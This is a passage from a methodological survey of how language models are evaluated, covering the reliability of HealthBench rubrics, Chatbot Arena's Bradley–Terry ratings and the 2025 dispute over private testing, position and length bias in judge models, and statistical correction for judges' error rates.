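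OpenAI tested the judge by comparing its marks with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data consist of 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairings of a reply with a consensus criterion. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would have high raw agreement. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", on which such a judge would score only about 0.44.

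GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open-weight judge, Gemma 4 31B, and 0.672 for the physicians when each one's marks were compared with the others'. The judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is a weak standard, because the physicians disagreed among themselves in 22.5% of the cases. The test also covered only the 34 consensus criteria, although most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation.

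*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, gives a rough estimate of how much such disagreement affects a single answer's score. Two physicians marked 911 criteria from 78 cases. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.51), and their scores for the same case differed by 23.5 percentage points on average. As with proofs, averaging over many cases can still give a useful comparison between models if these differences are mostly random.

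Unlike a single overall mark, a rubric shows where graders disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found the most disagreement, 30%, on criteria about asking for more context, and the least, 19%, on criteria about expressing uncertainty. Removing the votes of the seven most unusually harsh or lenient physicians lowered the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers were not the cause. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Adding the missing details might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, since this factor explained about 3% of the variation.

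Changing the judge can also change every score. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that, for all 11 models compared, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge trained to match physicians did. Gemma 4 31B judged more leniently than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's specific criteria but more strictly on the consensus ones. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under a single judge and does not compare its scores with published ones.

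In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. By November 2026, HealthBench no longer separated models well. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran eight models on it, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to much smaller ones, and their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. The collaboration therefore left HealthBench out of its index but kept the professional version.

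### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, has 525 cases drawn from conversations between clinicians and models about patient care, documentation and medical research. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), about a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately trying to find weaknesses in the models, and the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

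On a rubric-scored benchmark that OpenAI built and ran, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the company's ChatGPT for Clinicians at launch and 48.1 on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. They may have left out rubric points that seemed obvious to them, so their score is weak evidence that their advice was worse.

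The InclusionMed Collaboration's results from November 2026 show how newer models performed on different kinds of question. GPT-5.4 was the judge.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
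| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |

The Collaboration also divided the cases into five types of work. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on each, so its overall score must be at least 61.4, well above the 48.1 that GPT-5.4 scored in April. Small differences in the table may be noise, since only a few dozen cases test communication or calculation.

### Errors and merits that nobody listed

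If the answer about warfarin had recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, it would still have scored 87.5%, because none of the five criteria mentions the dose. A useful warning that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen would not have raised the score.

Farrow and colleagues measured how often rubrics miss errors. They took answers written by o3 and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a missed reason not to give a drug. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmarks' own rubrics.

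The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a success, the original answer's success rate against the altered one was 59.9% on HealthBench, where chance is 50%. On HealthBench Professional the result was close to chance, probably in part because its rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench. The rubrics were better at catching errors that their writers could anticipate, such as telling a seriously ill patient to wait. They often missed wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, although the clinicians agreed that these errors mattered.

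Farrow and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each type of error, caught 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but the judge also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. An evaluator also has to know in advance which errors to look for.

The second remedy was to split the answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. The researchers tried it on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, and it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of these flags may have been correct. The method is promising for finding claims that a physician should check, but too unreliable to deduct points automatically.

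Neither experiment tested how scoring handles merits that the rubric doesn't list. Rubric writers can add a general criterion such as "contains other useful advice", but the judge then has to decide what is useful, which brings back much of the overall judgment that the rubric was meant to replace.

### Separate checks or one overall judgment

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that whether checking an answer piece by piece makes a judge more accurate depends on which text the judge divides into claims. The judge had to say whether a reference answer supported a response fully, partly or not at all. It did so in one of four ways: listing the claims in the response, listing the claims in the reference, listing both, or making one overall judgment with correctness and completeness in mind.

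The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on three sets of 400 responses. In ASQA and QAMPARI, half the responses gave only about half of the reference's answers. In TruthfulQA, half were false.

| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| List claims in the response | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Overall judgment | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| List claims in the reference | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
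| List both | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

Listing the response's claims worked badly on ASQA because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 detected only 16% of the incomplete ASQA responses this way, but 87% when it listed the reference's claims. The four methods ranked in the same order on ASQA for the two other judges tested with all of them. Listing the reference's claims used 28% to 29% more tokens than an overall judgment.

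Zhang did not test weighted rubrics, but a rubric resembles the list of claims in the reference, since both list what an answer should contain. This may be why rubrics are good at finding omissions and bad at finding added errors. Farrow and colleagues instead searched for evidence on each claim in the response, so the two methods complement each other.

A method's measured performance also depends on how strict the labels are. Zhang relabelled 60 responses by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA responses as fully supported because their claims were correct. Under these labels, listing the response's claims did best for all three judges and listing the reference's claims did worst, though the difference was only three or four responses out of 60.

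### Coverage and the authors' views

A long answer is likely to meet many criteria, even if a shorter one would be more helpful. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts scores for length, which may affect which model leads. Before the adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 met more of the completeness criteria than GPT-6 Astra (84.2% against 73.9%, by weight) and slightly more of the medical accuracy criteria. After the adjustment, Astra scored higher in every medical specialty. The two sets of figures also use the weights differently, so the adjustment may not explain the whole change.

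Rubrics also reflect what their authors consider good practice. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's consensus criteria. By majority vote, the models labelled 70% as normative, meaning they concern what a response ought to do rather than a fact or procedure. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more normative wording. Location matters too. The InclusionMed Collaboration could assign 338 tasks in its index to a country or region, and 318 of them were set in the United States.

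*JHealthBench-L* addresses this by adapting the benchmark to Japan and having clinicians review the result. This can remove advice that doesn't fit the local health system, but it doesn't produce a single agreed standard, because the paper's two physicians still gave very different scores.

### Informal and non-native writing

A judge's scores can also depend on qualities it was instructed to ignore. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* with 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They wrote a good answer to each question, then made three versions meant to keep the same content, one with grammatical errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two open-weight models graded every answer from 1 to 10, using a description of each level, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard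 English.

The essays lost marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant penalty, which was 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in Qwen's mathematics grades. A judge can easily see that x = 4 is correct however the student writes it. The quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording, so some of the rewritten essays may actually have been less clear or precise.

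The instruction to ignore style did not eliminate the penalty. It may have reduced the penalty, but Jadhav and colleagues did not run the same test without the instruction. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. Specific yes-or-no criteria, such as "gives a reason why the opposing view is wrong", might reduce the effect of style on the mark, but the study tested only overall grades.

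## Comparing answers in pairs

A rubric only works if somebody can list in advance what a good answer contains, which few people could do for a wedding speech. With overall marks, the problem is that graders use the scale differently, as Selch and colleagues' judge models did. Evaluators therefore often ask only which of two answers is better, since a strict grader and a lenient one may still agree on that.

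### From votes to a rating

Suppose a user wants a short speech for his sister's wedding. The evaluator sends the request to two models and shows him both speeches without naming the models. He votes for the better speech or declares a tie. A judge model can vote in his place. A program then calculates one rating for each model from thousands of votes on different prompts and pairs of models.

The share of votes that a model wins would be a poor rating, because it depends on the opponents. If model X wins 70% of its votes against weak models and model Y wins 50% against strong ones, Y may well be better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe the usual solution, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each model i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

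P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The program finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, and the zero point of a leaderboard's scale is arbitrary.

Most leaderboards convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. One unit of s equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so the formula becomes

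P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and the stronger model should win 1/1.562 = 64% of the votes.

| Elo gap | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The formula also predicts results for models that haven't been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This prediction depends on assumptions that Singh and colleagues describe. Preferences must be transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A chain of comparisons must connect all the models, and the votes must be an unbiased sample.

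Even when the assumptions hold, a rating only measures how a model does against particular opponents, with particular prompts and voters. One wedding speech can beat another even if both are bad. A 64% win rate can mean that A is slightly better at everything, or much better at programming and worse at speeches. In the second case, A's rating would rise if more programmers joined the site, even though A had not changed. For the same reason, a rating of 1,200 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1,200 on another.

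### Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

Two projects from 2023 established this kind of comparison for chat models. One is Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can submit a prompt and vote on two anonymous responses. The site first used Elo's method, which adjusts the ratings after every vote, and later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Singh and colleagues, whose audit drew on about two million votes, call Chatbot Arena the de facto standard for comparing generative models.

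MT-Bench has a fixed set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MT-Bench data contain human votes on the answers of six models, with at least one vote for each comparison. Researchers can test judge models against these votes, although human judgment is not a very reliable standard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an agreement rate of 63% among MT-Bench's human annotators. Ties were allowed, so random votes would have agreed about a third of the time.

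Judge models can also replace the voters. In ArenaHard, a judge model compares answers to 500 prompts taken from the Arena, and Singh and colleagues report that its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. Pairwise ranking is used beyond chat too, for instance on the business files in Artificial Analysis's index.

### The 2025 dispute over the Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them did well on the Arena. The Arena's operators said the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version to the leaderboard.

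Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the release and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. They found no private tests by academic labs. Developers could test several variants and publish only the one they chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

Picking the best of several measured scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical, because the winner is usually the one with the luckiest votes. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures are incompatible, because adding variants can't lower the expected maximum. The operators, now called Arena, disputed the size of the effect, replying that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests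 and 3,000 votes and would vanish as new votes came in. They also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily.

A rough calculation supports the operators' figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes near an even match, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Elo points. The highest of 50 such measurements is too high by 2.25 standard errors on average, or 14 Elo points.

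*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the lower figure, simulated identical submissions, but a developer typically has several candidates that are good at different things. If voters really do like some of those candidates more than others, the selected one keeps its lead when new votes arrive. Arena considers this selection useful because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that such a model may merely suit the Arena's prompts and voters.

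They also ran a small experiment on the live site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. As Arena pointed out, the confidence intervals overlap, so chance would produce a gap like this. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not all noise, but one pair doesn't show how much versions usually differ.

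The other complaint was about the data developers get from seeing the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of this data went to companies with proprietary models, including 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because users like them. It also objected to an early figure of 8.8% for open models, which left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper now gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's own figure of 40.9%, so little disagreement remains about the share for open models.

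To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with different proportions of it. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard contains no human votes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do well on this kind of prompt without improving much elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many points any company gained on the real leaderboard.

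After the audit found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing while only 47 were officially listed as retired, Arena promised to mark retired models and state its testing policy more explicitly. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the published score will stay "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. The new votes address the risk that the published variant scored well by luck, but they don't reveal the scores of the variants that the developer discarded. Willison thought the operators had skipped that point in their first reply.

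### Swapping the order

A judge may favor whichever answer comes first. To detect this, evaluators swap the order of the answers and ask for a second verdict. Feng and colleagues did so with 1,120 pairs of answers and counted how often the two verdicts conflicted.

| Judge | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.2% |

These figures are upper limits on the effect of order, because they also include random changes of verdict and cases where the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. A judge that favours a position will pick the first-placed answer both times much more often than the second-placed answer both times, or the reverse.

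Averaging the results from both orders removes most of the bias. Suppose A would win 55% of votes from a judge with no preference for either position, which is a strength difference of 0.2, and the actual judge adds 1.0 to whichever answer comes first. A then wins 77% of the time when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. The average is 54%, close to the unbiased 55%. An evaluator who always showed A second would conclude that B was much better. Evaluators can also count conflicting verdicts as ties, but with the Llama judge that would leave a usable verdict on only about a quarter of the pairs. On a site with human voters, placing the answers in random order has the same effect as swapping them if there are enough votes.

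Judges are less consistent when the answers are similar. Feng and colleagues collected 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave conflicting verdicts in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. People did no better, with conflicts on up to 33% of pairs.

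The researchers also checked whether a judge's verdicts fit any ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent order. They counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce one. Six answers form 15 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. On complex tasks, the human judges' verdicts needed about 6.5 changes. About five of those would be needed just to reconcile the pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, so circular preferences added fewer changes than the total suggests.

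Feng and colleagues think judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write its own criteria first, conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed to produce a ranking fell by 11.0%. Panels of several judges improved results by up to 15%, while longer reasoning helped only slightly.

### Length, style and a judge's own answers

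A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every one of these consistency tests, since length puts any set of answers in order. Evaluators need other tests for it. They can pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and see whether it wins more votes, or estimate the effect from existing votes by adding length to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ + γ(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)))).

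Here Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the lengths of the two answers, and γ is the advantage from each additional word. The program fits γ together with the strengths. Suppose A is 100 Elo points ahead of B and its answers are typically 200 words longer. If the fitted value of γ makes 100 extra words worth 20 points, the adjustment removes 40 of the 100 points, so A would win about 59% of votes at equal length instead of 64%. The same method can adjust for style by counting headings, lists or bold text.

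Adjusting for length doesn't distinguish padding from substance, so if longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the model loses credit it earned. A padding experiment avoids this problem because the evaluator knows the content hasn't changed, but it covers only the kind of padding someone thought to test.

In Jadhav and colleagues' essay experiment, judges penalized informal language heavily enough to decide many close comparisons. But those judges gave overall marks, and the penalty may not fully carry over to pairs, where the judge can see that both essays make the same argument.

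A judge model may also prefer its own answers. Frequent votes for them are weak evidence of this, because the answers may be better, so the model's votes need to be compared with other voters' on the same pairs. If people choose a model's answers 55% of the time and the model itself chooses them 70% of the time, the excess is 15 percentage points. A judge may also be less accurate about its own work, as Dekoninck and colleagues found with proofs. Swapping the order of the answers fixes neither problem, and hiding the models' names may not help if the judge likes its own way of writing. The straightforward remedy is to leave a model out of the jury when its own answers are compared.

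### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can say which of two research plans is better, which is much harder than saying which wedding speech one prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

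At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about what coin tosses would give. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%. It reached 68% only for preferences in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. (A more conventional estimate gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.)

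The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable was only narrowly above chance. Its score is also inflated by being picked as the best of many, as on the Arena. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would have been nearly 60% on average. Fable's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored the proposals one at a time, which suggests it was not just lucky, but both tests used the same pairs.

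Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If its 60% overall comes from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the models' scores on those pairs by 17 points. This pattern looks more like a misreading of the task than a general lack of judgment.

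A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Fable also used few tokens and apparently could not search the web.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) got a very different result by scoring research judgment without using anyone's preferences. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on the results. The baseline for each of the eight tasks was the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded this baseline, reaching the same result with less than half the computation (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

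The two studies test different skills, so their results can both be right. In TasteVal the model learns from each experiment before it designs the next, whereas a judge in TASTE has to predict from a page of text whether a plan is worth pursuing. It is also unclear how much of the low score on TASTE comes from poor judgment by the models and how much comes from labels that other experts would reject about a quarter of the time.

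### Why expert questions are the hardest to judge

A voter's reaction is most of what an evaluator wants to know about a wedding speech, but for a medical answer or a research plan it matters only if it reflects something else, such as whether the advice is safe or the experiment would work. Voters who can't check this have to rely on what they can see, including confidence, length and layout. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. This goes further than the evidence it cites, an audit by Singh and colleagues that documents selective reporting and unequal access to data but did not test whether persuasive wrong answers win votes. The concern is still reasonable, especially for questions where ordinary users can't check the answers.

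Judge models have this problem too. They do well when given a reference answer, but expert questions often have none. When all the models being compared are good, their answers also tend to be close in quality, and Feng and colleagues' judges were least consistent on such answers.

Experts can check more, but they disagree too, and not only by mistake. Baig and colleagues classified the disagreements in the researchers' recorded discussions:

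| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time and clearer writing could fix the misreadings and the confusion, but would do little for the 44% of disagreements in the top two rows. Later experiments might show who was right about what will work, but they can't settle how much novelty is worth.

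### When raters disagree for good reasons

Suppose one model writes funny wedding speeches and another writes moving ones. Half the voters like jokes and choose the funny speech 80% of the time, while the other half choose it 20% of the time. Overall each model wins half the votes, so their ratings are equal. The choice of model matters considerably to almost every voter, but a reader of the leaderboard would conclude that it doesn't matter. If the share of voters who like jokes rose to 70%, the funny model would win 62% of the votes and lead by 85 points, even though neither model had changed.

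With three groups of voters, there may be no overall winner, even if every voter is consistent. If equal numbers of voters rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model can only give all three the same rating and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, but one model in each pair actually wins two-thirds of the votes.

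Chen and colleagues propose keeping the whole distribution of votes instead of the majority verdict. If three of five annotators prefer one answer, a conventional label records the same winner as if all five had. A judge that reports 95% confidence in that answer gets full marks for accuracy, as does one that reports 60%. To distinguish them, Chen and colleagues measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human shares pᵢ and the judge's probabilities qᵢ,

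KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero if the two match. With human votes split 60 to 40, the judge that reports 60% scores 0 and the overconfident one scores 0.56. Chen and colleagues trained judges to reduce this number, and report that they matched the spread of human votes better than judges trained on majority labels or untuned commercial models.

The method needs several votes on each pair. Five annotators give only a rough idea of how a larger group would split, and Chen and colleagues slightly distort the human shares during training so that the judge doesn't learn them too exactly. Some MT-Bench comparisons may have only one vote, which can't show disagreement. Even a well-measured 60–40 split could come from two camps or from voters who are all nearly indifferent. An evaluator can find out which by having the same people vote on many pairs and reporting each group's results separately.

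## Estimating a score from imperfect graders and repeated answers

Judge models, rule-based checkers and people all make grading mistakes. These mistakes bias a score up or down, and averaging over more answers doesn't remove the bias. The bias depends on both the grader and the model being graded, and an evaluator can estimate it using some reliable human grades. A score also depends on chance, because a model may get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others.

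### How grading errors shift a score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A judge model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers, but also 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The measured score is therefore 60%.

In general, let θ be the model's true accuracy, q₁ the judge's sensitivity, q₀ its specificity and p the share of answers it accepts. On average,

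p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. (The correction for guessing is the special case where q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 1 − 1/k.)

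This judge overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points looks like a gap of 6. But it still ranks models correctly on average if its error rates are the same for all of them.

### A false improvement

A judge's error rates often differ between models, as do those of the rule-based checkers in mathematics. Suppose a second model also gets 50 of the 100 questions right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on them is only 60%.

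| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Score | 60% | 65% |

The second model appears to be five points better, although the two are equally accurate.

There is good evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and grade one another's solutions without reference answers. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, the graders rejected substantially fewer of its wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of its correct ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in difficult open-ended mathematics. All three graders it examined in detail, including GPT-5, caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of two stronger models. *Justified or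 Just Convincing?* (2026) compared how well models' explanations helped other language models tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to score worst, mainly because of their wrong answers.

The judge's prompt can also create a false improvement. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the proportion of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples shown to the judge. Examples that leaned towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one video question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another. Examples that leaned equally far towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four sets of them.

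### What a correction costs in human grades

An evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. If n is the number of test answers that only the judge grades, and the calibration sample contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

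[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With the first model's numbers, 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, this is

(0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225)/0.36 = 0.00275.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 5.2 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would keep only the first term, without the denominator, and report 60% with a margin of 3 points, which excludes the true accuracy of 50%. Lee and colleagues simulated evaluations with these error rates and sample sizes at 21 levels of true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few levels.

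Most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample, so having the judge grade a million more answers would only reduce the margin from 10 points to 9.

The evaluator could instead skip the judge and have people grade 200 of the model's answers, chosen at random. Another option, prediction-powered inference, starts from the score those human grades give and uses the judge to adjust it. Suppose people accept 52% of the 200 answers, and the judge accepts 63% of the same 200 and 60% of the other 1,000. The 200 were probably slightly better than average, so the evaluator lowers the human figure by some fraction of the three-point difference. Lowering it by half the difference gives 50.5%. The best fraction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and it is zero if the two are unrelated.

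| Method, with 200 human grades and a true accuracy of 50% | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correct the judge's score for its error rates | ±10.3 points |
| Use the human grades alone | ±6.9 points |
| Adjust the human grades with 1,000 judge verdicts | ±5.7 points |

So this judge is too inaccurate for the correction to be worthwhile on a single model. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the correction is more precise than human grading alone only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are high enough. If the two are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition requires both to exceed about 85% when the model's true accuracy is 50%, and about 93% when it is 90%.

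Many judges don't meet this standard. Lee and colleagues tested seven on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models judge one another's answers. Calibrating the judge would have reduced the number of human grades needed for only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human grades as grading GPT-5.5 directly. These figures favour the judges, because they were calculated as if judge verdicts were free and the evaluator could easily find enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration.

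Evaluators can also make human grading more efficient without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and combined the results. With 200 human grades, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The method works even if the stated confidence is poorly calibrated, because it is used only to sort the answers into groups.

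### Impossible scores

The correction produces a score above 100% when the judge accepts a larger share of the test answers than of the correct calibration answers, and a score below zero when it accepts a smaller share than of the incorrect calibration answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates on that dataset fell below zero.

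Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 100%, which removes impossible values but doesn't fix what caused them. A score slightly above 100% may just be noise, but if the whole interval is above 100% before the cut, the judge probably behaves differently on the calibration answers than on the test answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the human grades make plausible. The restriction introduces a little bias but makes the estimates more stable. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when human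 grades were scarce.

### Reusing a calibration for another model

Correcting for error rates is attractive mainly because an evaluator can measure the rates once and apply them to many models without more human grading. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the calibration sample has a different share of correct answers from the test, as long as the error rates stay the same.

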